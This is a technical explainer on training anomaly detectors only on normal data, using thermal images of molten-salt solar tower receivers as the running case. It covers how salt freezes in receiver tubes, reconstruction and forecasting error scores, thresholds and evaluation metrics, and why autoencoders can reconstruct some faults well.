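# Training anomaly detectors on normal data only: reconstruction error as a score and where it fails for low-temperature and freezing faults

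## Molten-salt receivers, their freezing faults and the meaning of normal data

Anomaly detection identifies measurements that do not fit the normal behaviour of a machine or process. Plant engineers usually have long records of normal operation and very few records of faults, so a common approach is to fit a model to the normal records alone. The model either rebuilds each measurement from a compressed copy or predicts it from earlier ones, and a large error on a new measurement is treated as a sign of a fault. This works as long as faults look different from everything in the normal records, but some faults look just like normal operation at another hour of the day.

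Every few minutes, infrared cameras at a solar tower plant record the surface temperature of the receiver, the heat exchanger at the top of the tower. Operators expect a thermal image to show a cold receiver shortly after start-up, but the same image at midday, when the receiver should be at its hottest, means that something has gone wrong. In *Detecting Abnormal Operations in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, Patra, Sournac and Ben Taieb (2024) show examples of both from a year of images at a working plant and note that only the context distinguishes them.

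### The receiver and its day

In a tower plant, a field of mirrors called heliostats follows the sun and reflects its light onto the receiver. Molten salt absorbs the heat as it flows through the receiver's vertical metal tubes, which are set side by side in panels. At Solar Two, a demonstration plant in California in the late 1990s, the receiver had 24 panels of 32 tubes each and stood about 76 metres above the ground. *Receiver System* (Litwin, 2002), an account of what the receiver's manufacturer, Boeing, learned there, reports that salt came from a "cold" tank at 290 °C, left the receiver at 565 °C and went down to a hot tank. Commercial receivers still aim for 565 °C at the outlet. When electricity is in demand, the plant pumps hot salt through a steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. *Concentrating Solar Power Best Practices Study* (Mehos, Price and colleagues, 2020), a survey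 of operators and builders for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, reports that one hot and one cold tank can store enough heat to run a 100-megawatt plant for at least 12 hours.

The drawback of this storage is that the salt freezes at a high temperature. Reisch, Frantz and colleagues (2024), in *Commissioning of a Preheat Strategy of a Molten Salt Test Receiver*, describe the usual mixture as 60% sodium nitrate and 40% potassium nitrate by weight. It begins to freeze at 238 °C and is solid at about 221 °C. Salt from the cold tank is therefore only about 50 °C above the temperature at which it begins to freeze.

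Because of that narrow margin, the operators drain the receiver in the evening so that no salt stands in it overnight. At Solar Two they also switched off the electric heating on the pipes, and the whole system cooled to the outdoor temperature. The next morning, the operators start by preheating the system. Electric cables can warm most of the pipework, but they would not survive on the tube faces that take the concentrated sunlight, so a few heliostats warm the empty tubes instead.

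Reisch and colleagues preheated the tubes of a small test receiver in Jülich, Germany, from about 50 °C to 290 °C in roughly half an hour. They had to heat the tubes slowly because air inside an empty tube conducts heat poorly, and a large temperature difference between the lit front and the dark back shortens the tube's life. In their first trials they aimed all the heliostats at one point, and the centre of the receiver reached its target temperature while the outer parts stayed below the temperature at which salt crystallises. Averaging the temperature over the whole surface would have hidden these cold areas.

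The next phase is filling. Solar Two's operators first circulated salt up and down the tower through a bypass, and let it into the panels only once the panels were warm. Then more heliostats turn to the receiver and the power phase begins. Patra and colleagues divide this phase into a start segment, when the receiver warms up, a middle segment, when it stays hot, and an end segment, when it cools down as the day closes. A healthy image from the power phase shows a smooth gradient, because the salt heats up as it flows through the panel. Finally, the operators drain the salt, the panels cool, and the cycle starts again.

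Over a single day, a healthy receiver heats from the temperature of the night air to more than 500 °C and cools again, so no temperature in this range is abnormal in itself. Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) note in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* that a cold surface is expected during preheating but may signal a failure during power production.

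### How salt freezes in a tube, and what the camera sees

Salt can freeze while draining from the receiver or while filling it. During draining, the simplest cause is a drain valve that fails to open without anyone noticing, so the salt stays in its panel and cools. Pacheco, Ralph and colleagues (1995), in *Results of Molten Salt Panel and Component Experiments for Solar Central Receivers*, deliberately reproduced this at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. They shut the valves on two full panels, which reached the freezing point 25 minutes after the pump had stopped. Because the panels were sheltered, the team expected a receiver in the open air to cool much faster. A working drain can also be too slow. Solar Two's designers had allowed 60 seconds for draining, and Litwin later recommended 10 to 20 seconds.

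When salt enters the receiver, the danger is that it will freeze at cold spots. At Solar Two, stray sunlight warped the covers over the ends of the panels, and wind blew in through the gaps, making the pipes behind the covers hard to preheat. An infrared camera in the heliostat field showed that several tubes were sometimes frozen during filling. The operators then had to keep the weak preheating light on the panels until the blockage cleared. Nobody established whether those tubes had frozen during the morning's filling or the previous evening's draining.

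Molten salt can flow through a cold pipe without freezing it shut if it moves fast enough, as the Sandia team found by pumping salt through pipes at outdoor temperature. The salt loses heat to the metal as it advances, so whether it blocks the pipe depends on the pipe's width, the flow speed, the distance to cover and the starting temperature. The team estimated that Solar Two's receiver could be started at 93 °C, far below the salt's freezing point. However, one of three cold starts on an earlier test receiver had left it partly frozen.

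Most of the damage happens during thawing, because this salt expands as it melts and pushes against the tube wall if it cannot escape. The Sandia team therefore thawed its panels from the bottom up, adding one heliostat beam at a time so that the liquid salt could drain, which still took hours. After two freeze-thaw cycles, the worst-affected tube had a permanent strain of more than 4%, and the team found no pattern in the deformation. Mehos and colleagues report that operators have thawed frozen receivers at commercial plants with similar care, and that the extent of any lasting deformation there is generally unknown.

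Finding the blockage was hard too. Pacheco and colleagues had more than 41 thermocouples (electrical thermometers) on 24 tubes and the four larger pipes that fed them, but could not tell where the plugs were. Solid salt remained even when every thermocouple read above the melting point. They suggested an infrared camera, which covers the whole visible surface at once. *Advancements in Failure Analysis Techniques for Concentrated Solar Power Systems* (Guerguer and Naamane, 2025) also lists blockages among the problems that thermal imaging helps to identify. However, some of the plugs that were hardest to clear at Sandia were in stretches of tube under the insulation, where no camera could have seen them.

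What a camera sees of a frozen tube depends on the phase of the day. During power production the plug makes the tube look hot, which seems odd until one writes down where the heat goes:

heat absorbed from sunlight = heat carried off by the salt + heat lost to the surroundings

In a working tube, the salt carries off most of the heat the tube absorbs. If the tube is blocked, the salt stops removing heat while the mirrors keep delivering the same light, so the metal heats up until it loses as much heat to the air and surroundings as it absorbs. In preheating tests in Jülich, about 16 kilowatts per square metre was enough to bring tubes without salt to 290 °C, whereas a commercial salt receiver takes up to about 1,000 at its brightest point. Mehos and colleagues describe a plant where a fault in the control logic turned several hundred heliostats onto the receiver while no salt was moving,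 and six minutes of this permanently damaged about a dozen tubes. A single blocked tube among working neighbours heats up in the same way on a smaller scale, and shows up as a narrow vertical streak. Patra and colleagues report such high-temperature streaks in their images of freezing.

Litwin states that a frozen section appears as a cold region on the infrared camera during preheating and filling. This is probably because the weak preheating light has to warm and melt the solid salt as well as heat the metal, while in the empty tubes next to it there is only metal to heat. The same plug can therefore appear as a cold patch in the morning before the plant starts and as a hot streak once it runs.

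A hot streak does not prove that salt has frozen, because a tube overheats whenever its flow stops, whatever the cause. At Solar Two, solid debris from a disintegrating pipe once plugged several receiver tubes. The camera shows that flow has stopped, but someone still has to find out why.

This section therefore distinguishes freezing faults from low-temperature faults. A *freezing fault* is salt that has solidified in a receiver tube and blocks the flow. A *low-temperature fault* is a receiver, or part of one, that is colder than it should be at that point of the operating day. The two overlap in the morning, when a frozen section is also cold. During power production they look different and pose different problems for a detector. A freezing fault then appears as a hot streak, a shape that healthy images lack, whereas an evenly cold receiver at noon closely resembles healthy images from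 every morning and evening.

### Why there are so few examples of faults

Freezing is rare, but plants must expect it. Pacheco, in *Assessment of molten-salt solar central-receiver freeze-up and recovery events*, judged it very likely that a receiver would freeze by accident at some time in a plant's life, through a broken part or an operator's mistake. Freezing happened repeatedly at Solar Two. Commercial receivers have better-designed panel ends and no longer freeze routinely; Mehos and colleagues found that freezing had happened a few times at certain plants and never at others. Anyone who wants to train a program on examples of freezing therefore has only a handful of cases, spread over plants with different receivers and cameras.

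Staging more cases would mean deforming tubes on purpose, as at Sandia. Cases are also hard to share because companies keep much of their operating experience private. Estievenart and colleagues point out that the experts at a plant do not know every possible type of failure in advance, so even a large collection of past faults would not include new types. A camera that delivers an image every one to five minutes for a year also produces far more images than anyone can label by eye, and for many of them an expert would have to look up the time of day before deciding.

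### Two meanings of "normal data"

*Normal-only training* means fitting a detector only to data from normal operation. It needs no examples of faults, and in principle it can respond to a fault that nobody has seen before. However, someone has to check that the training data are normal. Patra and colleagues started with no labels, so they labelled part of their images using rules and expert review, and trained only on images labelled normal.

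A looser practice is to train on unlabelled data and assume that most of it is normal, as Estievenart and colleagues state they do for their training set. This saves the work of sorting, but the model also learns any faults in the data as normal, and a fault that lasted for weeks may appear in thousands of training samples. At Solar Two, the north-western panels received too much sunlight for many weeks; the control system gave no warning and the operators did not notice the high temperatures. A detector trained on data from those weeks, on the assumption that no complaints meant normal operation, would have learned to accept overheated panels.

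Papers in this field call both practices "unsupervised", so readers cannot tell from that word alone which one produced a result. Both practices still require some labelled faults to measure how many faults the finished detector misses.

### Scores, alarms and two measures of success

A trained detector gives each new measurement an *anomaly score*, a number that should be higher the less normal the measurement is. The *threshold* is the score above which a measurement counts as anomalous. There are several ways to choose it, some of which need no labelled faults. A *false alarm* is a normal measurement that scores above the threshold, and a *missed fault* is a fault that scores below it. Raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms and add missed faults. The false-alarm rate is usually the share of all normal measurements that raise false alarms, and the missed-fault rate is the share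 of all faults that are missed.

Even a small false-alarm rate can do harm. A camera that takes one image every three minutes produces 200 images in a ten-hour day, so a rate of 1% means about two false alarms a day. These add to the many other alarms in a control room. In the accident with the misdirected heliostats, the operator, faced with numerous alarms, did not notice for six minutes that the receiver was lit.

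The cold receiver at noon is a *contextual anomaly*, a measurement that is normal in one situation and a fault in another. If a detector computes its score *s*(*x*) from the image *x* alone, identical morning and noon images get the same score, so any threshold raises an alarm for both or for neither, however the detector was trained. Only a score *s*(*x*, *t*) that also depends on the time *t*, or on something else that reveals the situation, such as the preceding images, can separate them. Real images are rarely identical, so a detector may find some small difference between them, but training on normal data alone doesn't teach it that the difference matters.

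Researchers mostly use two measures to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The first is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where "receiver" is a term from radio engineering and is unrelated to solar receivers. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to give faults lower anomaly scores than normal samples.

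The second is the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, and recall is the share of faults that raise an alarm. Each threshold gives one pair of values, and the pairs together trace the curve. The AUPR's chance level depends on the share of faults in the test set. If a detector assigns scores at random, about that share of its alarms are real faults at any threshold, so its AUPR is close to that share.

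A detector that, at some threshold, catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal measurements will give 80 correct alarms and 10 false ones on a test set of 100 faults and 100 normal measurements, a precision of 89%. If the test set instead has 1,900 normal measurements from the same plant, the false alarms rise to 190 and precision drops to 30%. The AUROC stays the same because it measures how often a fault scores higher than a normal measurement, which doesn't depend on how many of each there are. But the chance level for the AUPR falls from 50% to 5%, so an AUPR of 30% would be worse than guessing on the first test set and six times better than guessing on the second.

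An AUPR means little unless the share of anomalies in the test data is known, and an AUROC alone can hide more false alarms than any control room would tolerate. Patra and colleagues, for example, report an AUROC of 86% but an AUPR of 29% for one detector on images from the start and end segments.

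## How reconstruction and forecasting errors become alarms

To get from normal records to an alarm, engineers collect and scale the data, cut them into windows or images, fit the model, score its errors and set a threshold. The early steps partly determine which faults the score can reveal.

### Preparing the data

Some normal data have to stay out of training, because a model usually reproduces its training data better than new data. Patra and colleagues divided their thermal images by whole days. Days without faults went into the training, validation and test sets, and days with faults went only into the validation and test sets. Splitting by day is sensible because images taken a few minutes apart are almost the same, so a test image is hardly new if its neighbour was in the training set.

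Next comes scaling. The anomaly score usually adds up squared errors across all sensors, so a sensor with large numbers, such as a pressure in pascals, would drown out a temperature in degrees. Min-max scaling brings every sensor to the same range:

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the sensor's lowest and highest values in the normal training data. After scaling, normal values lie between 0 and 1, and faulty values may fall outside that range. But if the training data include the morning warm-up, the temperature of a cold receiver at noon falls well inside it.

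Scaling can also account for operating conditions. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) gives the example of a train's brakes, which may be hot on a descent but should not be on level track. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with simulated jet engines, whose temperatures and pressures change with the flight conditions. They fitted a small neural network to predict each sensor's normal value from three settings that describe those conditions, then subtracted the prediction from the reading to get the deviation from normal.

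The same subtraction could flag a receiver that is at 300 °C at noon, when it is usually much hotter. This only works if the plant records everything that determines the expected temperature, which depends on more than the time of day when it is cloudy.

Engineers often group consecutive measurements into overlapping windows because a single measurement may not show a slow change. The jet-engine detector used windows of ten operating cycles.

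### Rebuilding a measurement

The simplest model that compresses and rebuilds data is principal component analysis (PCA). Let *x* be a measurement with *D* numbers, after subtracting each sensor's average. PCA finds a smaller number *d* of directions along which the normal data vary most and stores them as the rows of a matrix *W*. The compressed copy is *z* = *Wx*, and the rebuilt measurement is *x̂* = *W*ᵀ*z*. PCA chooses *W* to make the total squared error on the *n* normal training samples as small as possible:

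minimise Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *W*ᵀ*W x*ᵢ‖², subject to *WW*ᵀ = *I*

The condition keeps the directions perpendicular to each other and of length one.

Suppose two thermometers on the same pipe always rise and fall by the same amount in normal operation. PCA can then describe both readings with one direction, along which they deviate equally from their averages. If both thermometers read 3 degrees above average, PCA rebuilds the measurement exactly and the squared error is 0. If one reads 3 degrees above average and the other 1 degree, PCA rebuilds both as 2 degrees above average, and the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. Neither reading is unusual by itself, so separate limits on each sensor would miss the mismatch that causes this error.

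An autoencoder replaces the two matrix multiplications with neural networks, so it can also follow curved relations. An encoder φₑ compresses *x* into *z*, and a decoder φ_d turns *z* back into a full measurement. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to

minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − φ_d(φₑ(*x*ᵢ))‖²

With no further restriction, the best solution would be to copy every input unchanged. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that the model would then have learned nothing about the data. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, where *z* has far fewer numbers than *x*. In *LSTM vs. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026), Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues built an autoencoder that reduces 51 sensor readings to 8 numbers through layers of 36 and 12, then expands them again in the reverse order. Patra and colleagues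 compressed thermal images much further, resizing each one to 256 by 256 pixels and reducing these 65,536 values to 128.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the anomaly score of a new measurement is its reconstruction error:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

### Predicting the next measurement

A forecaster never sees the measurement that it has to reproduce. It predicts it from the last *K* measurements, and the score is the forecasting error:

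*x̂*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ₋ₖ, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), *s* = ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ‖²

Training again minimises the average squared error on normal data. Patra and colleagues predicted each new image from the previous 30, which span between half an hour and two and a half hours at their plant. The encoder of an autoencoder compresses each of the 30 images, and the method attaches the time since the previous image and the time since the day's operation began. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, condenses the 30 items into one. A decoder then produces the predicted image from this summary and the same two times for the new image. Early in the day, when there are fewer than 30 images, the method repeats the first one to make up the number.

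Detecting a contextual anomaly requires a score that depends on context, and this one depends on the time and the preceding images as well as the image itself. After a morning of hot images, the forecaster should predict another hot one, so a suddenly cold receiver produces a large error. If the receiver has been cold for hours, all 30 earlier images are cold too, and only the time since the start can reveal the fault.

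The individual pixel errors also form a picture. In images of freezing, Patra and colleagues found high errors on the hot streaks, so an operator can see which tubes to check.

Forecasting has more trouble with a *frozen reading*, a sensor value that stays constant because the instrument or its connecting line has failed. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, inserted artificial faults into the hourly records of 12 electricity meters. Their forecasting models detected spikes and drops fairly easily but did badly on flat lines and stuck values, even though the forecasts were made from data without the inserted faults. A stuck value is probably hard to detect because it stays close to the forecast until the true value moves away from it.

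### The assumption behind the score

The method depends on the assumption that a model fitted to normal data will reproduce normal data well and faults badly. Sun and Fink (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*. Training enforces only the first half of it, because the squared loss is computed only on normal samples. Minimising the loss makes the errors on normal data small but does not directly constrain the errors on other data.

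The bottleneck is supposed to make the model reproduce faults poorly. The argument is that normal measurements lie close to a line or surface with far fewer dimensions than the measurements, like the diagonal in the thermometer example. A model with a narrow bottleneck can reproduce points on this surface and little else, so a fault that lies off the surface gets a large error. This is plausible for many faults, though there are proofs that a model can also reproduce some faults well.

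A detector can also raise false alarms if its training data leave out part of normal operation. Sun and Fink note that newly installed machines rarely have records of all their normal conditions. A condition missing from the records may look like a fault when it first occurs.

One-class methods start from the same normal data but draw a boundary around them. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for a small sphere, with centre *c* and radius *R*, that contains most of the training samples:

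minimise *R*² + (1/(ν*n*)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖² − *R*²)

The second term adds a penalty for each sample outside the sphere. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of training samples that can fall outside, so it roughly fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. A sphere is a crude shape for real data, so most versions first transform the measurements. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to move all normal samples close to *c* and uses the distance from *c* as the score. This training also has a trivial solution, in which the network sends every input to *c* and so has no training error but detects nothing.

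These methods detect a fault only if it lies outside the boundary around the normal data, however well an autoencoder would reconstruct it. If the normal images include cold mornings, a receiver that is cold at noon lies inside that boundary, so replacing an autoencoder with a boundary method does not solve the problem of context.

The two approaches can also work together. Bouketta and colleagues describe how Yuan and colleagues compressed vibration signals from train axles with an autoencoder variant and drew an elliptical boundary around the compressed values. This method found rail surface defects as shallow as 0.03 millimetres without labelled faults, so a physically tiny fault can produce a signal far from normal data. A third family of detectors uses likelihood scores, which measure how improbable a new measurement is.

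### From scores to alarms

Plain squared error treats all errors of the same size alike. Suppose that a model usually misses one sensor by about 10 units and another by about 1. An error of 3 adds 9 to the score in either case, although it is ordinary for the first sensor and three times the usual size for the second. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

*D* = √((*x* − *x̂*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *x̂*))

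Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's errors on normal data. It describes how large each sensor's errors usually are and which errors tend to occur together. If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, an error of 3 gives a distance of 0.3 on the first sensor and 3 on the second. Correia and colleagues, cited in Bouketta and colleagues' survey, found this distance more robust than plain squared error on railway sensor data. It suits a few dozen sensors better than whole images, since the covariance matrix for 65,536 pixels has more than four billion entries.

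The usual way to set a threshold without labelled faults is to take a percentile of the scores on normal data. Wen and Chen used the 95th percentile of the training scores, which leaves 5% of them above the threshold. It is safer to use scores on separate normal data, because a model's errors tend to be smaller on its training data than on new data.

A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores flags 1% of normal images. With 300 normal images a day, operators should expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 false alarms a day. If false alarms occurred independently, only about one day in 20 would pass without any.

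Reducing false alarms to one a month would require a threshold at roughly the 99.99th percentile, which nobody can estimate from a small sample. With 1,000 normal images, even the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest scores, and a few unnoticed faults among them would raise the threshold. The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over the day. If all three of a day's false alarms fell among 30 images from the start and end segments, the rate there would be 10%.

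Another simple rule sets the threshold at the mean of the normal scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation. In the jet-engine study, the multiple was 2.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of normal windows would exceed this threshold, but the actual false-alarm rates were between 1.5% and 3.7%. Squared errors often have a long tail of high values, which is a reason to prefer percentiles. These rules all assume that future normal data will resemble the data used to set the threshold, though some methods add a statistical guarantee under stated conditions.

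Because machines age and conditions change, some engineers let the threshold follow recent scores. A slow fault could then raise the threshold along with the scores. Sun and Fink warn that models that adapt to each new batch of data may similarly learn to treat a fault in the batch as normal.

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row. Sun and Fink build it into the score by replacing each value with the lowest in a window of *l* scores:

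*s̃*ᵢ = min(*s*ᵢ, …, *s*ᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)

The lowest score exceeds the threshold only if all the others do. For the jet engines, Sánchez and colleagues propose waiting for five consecutive windows above the threshold, but they leave the best number to future work. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, requiring two in a row would reduce them from three a day to about one a month. The real reduction is smaller because neighbouring scores are related. A cloud can affect several images, and neighbouring ten-cycle windows share nine cycles.

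Requiring persistence delays the alarm. With images one to five minutes apart, five in a row span 4 to 20 minutes. In the accident with the misdirected heliostats, six minutes were enough to damage the tubes permanently.

### Tests in which the method works

One of the method's best results comes from the pump study. Sánchez and colleagues had several months of minute-by-minute readings of pressure, flow, vibration and motor current from 51 sensors, after excluding one that recorded no data. Maintenance staff had marked seven faults, which lasted between 42 minutes and almost six days. The team trained on about 185,000 normal minutes and tested on the remaining tenth of the normal data and all seven faults.

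An autoencoder that rebuilt five-minute windows had no better recall than one that rebuilt single minutes. Both reached 99.7%, with false alarms on about 5% of normal data. A version of the single-minute model that used the Mahalanobis distance in both training and scoring reached 99.9% at about the same false-alarm rate.

The team mapped 5,000 measurements with t-SNE, which places similar measurements close together, and most of these faults formed clusters well outside the normal region. t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances, so the map shows that the groups are separate but not how far apart they are. The few fault points that overlapped the normal region came from the early stages of certain faults, and the few missed measurements came from the beginning or end of a fault.

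The separation is wide because almost all the faulty data come from a pump that had already broken down. *K-Nearest Neighbors for Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance in Water Pumping Systems* (da Silva and Maitelli, 2025) describes what is evidently the same log, with seven failures at identical times. The log has 7 minutes labelled "broken" and 14,477 labelled "recovering". Together these make 14,484 minutes, exactly the total for the seven faults in the pump study. The recall of 99.7% therefore measures how well the detector recognises a broken-down pump, and is not evidence that it gives a warning before the breakdown.

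The precision of 93% comes from test data in which faults made up 42%, compared with only 6.6% of the whole log. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision over the whole log would be about 58%, and a healthy day would contain about 73 minutes with false alarms. The true false-alarm rate might be higher, because the normal test minutes came from the same months as the training data, apparently chosen at random, so many had close neighbours in the training set. The false alarms often fell on days with unusual air temperatures or during start-ups and shutdowns, which a solar receiver goes through every day.

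The jet-engine study used C-MAPSS, a widely used set of simulated engine records from NASA. Sánchez and colleagues trained an LSTM autoencoder on the first 85% of each engine's life and counted the last 10% as faulty. Leaving a 5% gap between the two kept early wear out of the training data. In one engine they show in detail, the reconstruction error stayed low for about 180 cycles, began to rise around cycle 185 and crossed the threshold at cycle 195, the start of the last 10%.

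The records do not mark when wear begins, so the 90% point is a convention. Still, it places the faults at the end of a long decline, when an engine should differ most from its healthy state. Only about 1% of the test windows counted as faulty, probably because many of the benchmark's test records stop well before failure. The results from both studies, with the single-minute autoencoder and plain squared error for the pump, were:

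| Test | Share of faults | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 42% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 93% |
| Engines, one flight condition, one type of wear | 0.8% | 98.1% | 3.4% | 20% |
| Engines, one flight condition, two types of wear | 1.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Engines, six flight conditions, one type of wear | 1.3% | 79.9% | 1.8% | 37% |
| Engines, six flight conditions, two types of wear | 1.1% | 72.5% | 1.5% | 34% |

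The pump detector had the highest false-alarm rate, but also by far the highest precision because its test set contained so many faults. For the engines, 60 to 80 percent of alarms were false. The team argues that this is acceptable because a missed fault in an aircraft engine costs far more than an unnecessary inspection, and experts would review each alarm before anyone acted on it.

The drop in recall with six flight conditions is more relevant to a solar receiver, which also has several normal states. Recall fell even though the team had subtracted the expected effect of the flight conditions, and they attribute the drop to what remained of that effect. The threshold may explain part of the drop, since the false-alarm rate also fell by about half.

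Wen and Chen tested detectors on the 100 engines with one flight condition and one type of wear, always on engines absent from the training data. They counted the last 30 cycles as faulty. Their autoencoder reached an AUROC of 95.7%, and an isolation forest, which scores a measurement by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, reached 95.2%. The autoencoder works well here, but the isolation forest is much simpler, reconstructs nothing and works almost as well, so severe wear seems to be easy to detect with any method.

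Less obvious faults are harder to detect. On sound recordings of real pumps in factory noise, the best AUROC in Wen and Chen's comparison was 69.4%, from a boundary method. Sun and Fink used test rigs with flowing water and air, where experimenters had deliberately introduced faults, often gradually. Their basic autoencoder reached an AUROC of 95% for a wrongly pressurised pipe but 61% for a blocked air line, and on a second rig it scored 50%, no better than chance, for a diverted flow. The operating conditions had also changed since training, which may partly explain the weak results. Adapting the detector to the new conditions raised the AUROC to 78% for the diverted flow but left it at 61% for the blocked air line.

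## Mathematical reasons why a fault can be reconstructed well

A fault can get a low anomaly score for three reasons. The measurement may lack the information that distinguishes the fault from normal operation, such as the time of day. The model may be able to rebuild data unlike anything in its training set. Or the squared error may be small for a value that almost never occurs in normal operation. A remedy for one of these problems often does not fix the others.

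### Missing context

A detector that uses only the image gives identical images identical scores, which limits how well it can do on a whole year of data. Suppose that faulty noon images look just like the normal cold images from the start and end of the day. At any threshold, the share of faults that raise an alarm then equals the share of normal cold images that do. To catch 80% of the faults, the detector has to raise false alarms on 80% of the normal cold images. On a day with 300 normal images, 30 of them cold, that means 24 false alarms.

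The AUROC can still look excellent. If the detector scores every cold image above every hot one, a fault outranks the 90% of normal images that are hot and, on average, half of the cold ones, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. But nothing in the normal data indicates that cold is worse than hot. If the detector instead scores every hot image above every cold one, perhaps because hot images have more detail to reconstruct, the AUROC for the same faults is 5%.

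Adding the time or the preceding images to the input lets the model distinguish morning from noon, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Two tubes and a linear model

Suppose that two neighbouring receiver tubes always have equal temperatures in normal operation, somewhere between 300 and 550 °C. Plotted against each other, the normal readings lie on a diagonal line from (300, 300) to (550, 550). As with the two thermometers earlier, PCA with one component replaces both readings by their average:

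(*a*, *b*) → ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2), with squared error (*a* − *b*)²/2

Four midday measurements then get these scores:

| Tube temperatures (°C) | Condition | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (320, 320) | Receiver far too cold for midday | (320, 320) | 0 |
| (250, 250) | Colder than any normal record | (250, 250) | 0 |
| (500, 510) | Harmless mismatch | (505, 505) | 50 |
| (540, 650) | Second tube blocked | (595, 595) | 6,050 |

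The model is very good at detecting the blocked tube, which is how a freezing fault appears during power production. It can't usefully detect the two low-temperature faults because they get the lowest score, so any threshold that catches them also flags the harmless mismatch.

The two cold measurements score 0 for different reasons. A healthy receiver passes through (320, 320) every morning, so this pair is in the training data and only the time of day makes it a fault. The pair (250, 250) is not in the training data, and a lower limit of 300 °C on each sensor would catch it. The model misses it because PCA stores how the two temperatures are related but not the range in which the plant recorded them.

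Adding the clock time as a third input does not fix the first problem for a linear model with two components. Normal data then follow a curve, with both temperatures rising after start-up, staying high and falling again in the evening. The model can fit this curve perfectly by using the whole plane in which the two temperatures are equal and the time is anything. That plane also contains (320, 320, noon), so the error is still 0. The input now contains the information needed to detect the fault, but the model reconstructs the temperature and the time independently.

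A forecaster works better here because it uses the time as an input without having to reconstruct it. If it predicts 540 °C for both tubes at noon, the pair (320, 320) has a squared error of 2 × 220² = 96,800.

### From linear models to neural networks

The blindness to (250, 250) is a general property of linear models, as Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show in a proof that builds on work from the 1980s. Take the matrix *W* of PCA directions, for which *WW*ᵀ = *I*, choose any *d* numbers *c* and construct the measurement *v* = *W*ᵀ*c*. PCA rebuilds it as

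*W*ᵀ*Wv* = *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)*c* = *W*ᵀ*c* = *v*

The model reconstructs *v* exactly, however large the numbers in *c* are. A point that starts at the outer edge of the training data and keeps moving outwards along the stored directions therefore gets arbitrarily far from every training sample, while its reconstruction error stays at 0.

A linear autoencoder has the same flaw as PCA, because at its best solution the encoder uses the same directions. The encoder may mix those directions with an invertible matrix, but the decoder applies the inverse, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The network's bias terms don't help, since they only subtract the averages.

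Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. Bouman and Heskes show that a ReLU network trained on data along a diagonal can also extrapolate perfectly. For the two tubes, one unit is enough to see why:

*h* = max(0, (*a* + *b*)/2 − *k*), rebuilt measurement = (*h* + *k*, *h* + *k*)

Any *k* up to 300 rebuilds all the normal data without error, so the training loss does not favor one value over another. With *k* = 300, the unit switches off below 300 °C, so the network rebuilds (250, 250) as (300, 300), with an error of 5,000. With *k* = 200, the unit stays on and the error is 0. Only the network with *k* = 300 detects the fault, although both give the same output for every normal measurement, including any held back for validation.

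No general proof covers larger networks, but there is an explanation for why they can reconstruct faults well. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are switched on. Far enough outside the training data, moving further out switches no more units on or off, so the network acts like a linear model and may extrapolate like one. If the encoder and decoder do not match perfectly there, the error stays low only up to some distance.

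Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders with a one-number bottleneck on artificial two-dimensional data, then mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. With a single cluster of normal points, a ReLU network reconstructed some points far outside the cluster better than it reconstructed much of the normal region. The areas of misleadingly low error were larger when the normal points lay along a curve. With two clusters, the error was also low in part of the gap between them.

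Sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, largely prevented the extrapolation but not the interpolation. In a strip between the two clusters, the reconstruction error was still lower than for many normal points. Interpolation is probably the bigger problem for a receiver, because most faulty temperatures lie between the coldest and the hottest normal ones.

The same team then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to two numbers, so they could decode a grid of compressed values into pictures and pass each picture through the autoencoder again. After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found a picture that resembled none of them but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. When the autoencoder was trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61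 for the training images.

These pictures prove that the failure exists in a trained image network, but they are little help in estimating how common it is. The team searched for them among the decoder's own outputs, which are the pictures an autoencoder is most likely to rebuild well. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A real fault has a physical cause and may not resemble anything the decoder can produce. An evenly cold receiver does resemble something the decoder can produce, however, because the decoder had to reproduce the cold receivers in the morning images.

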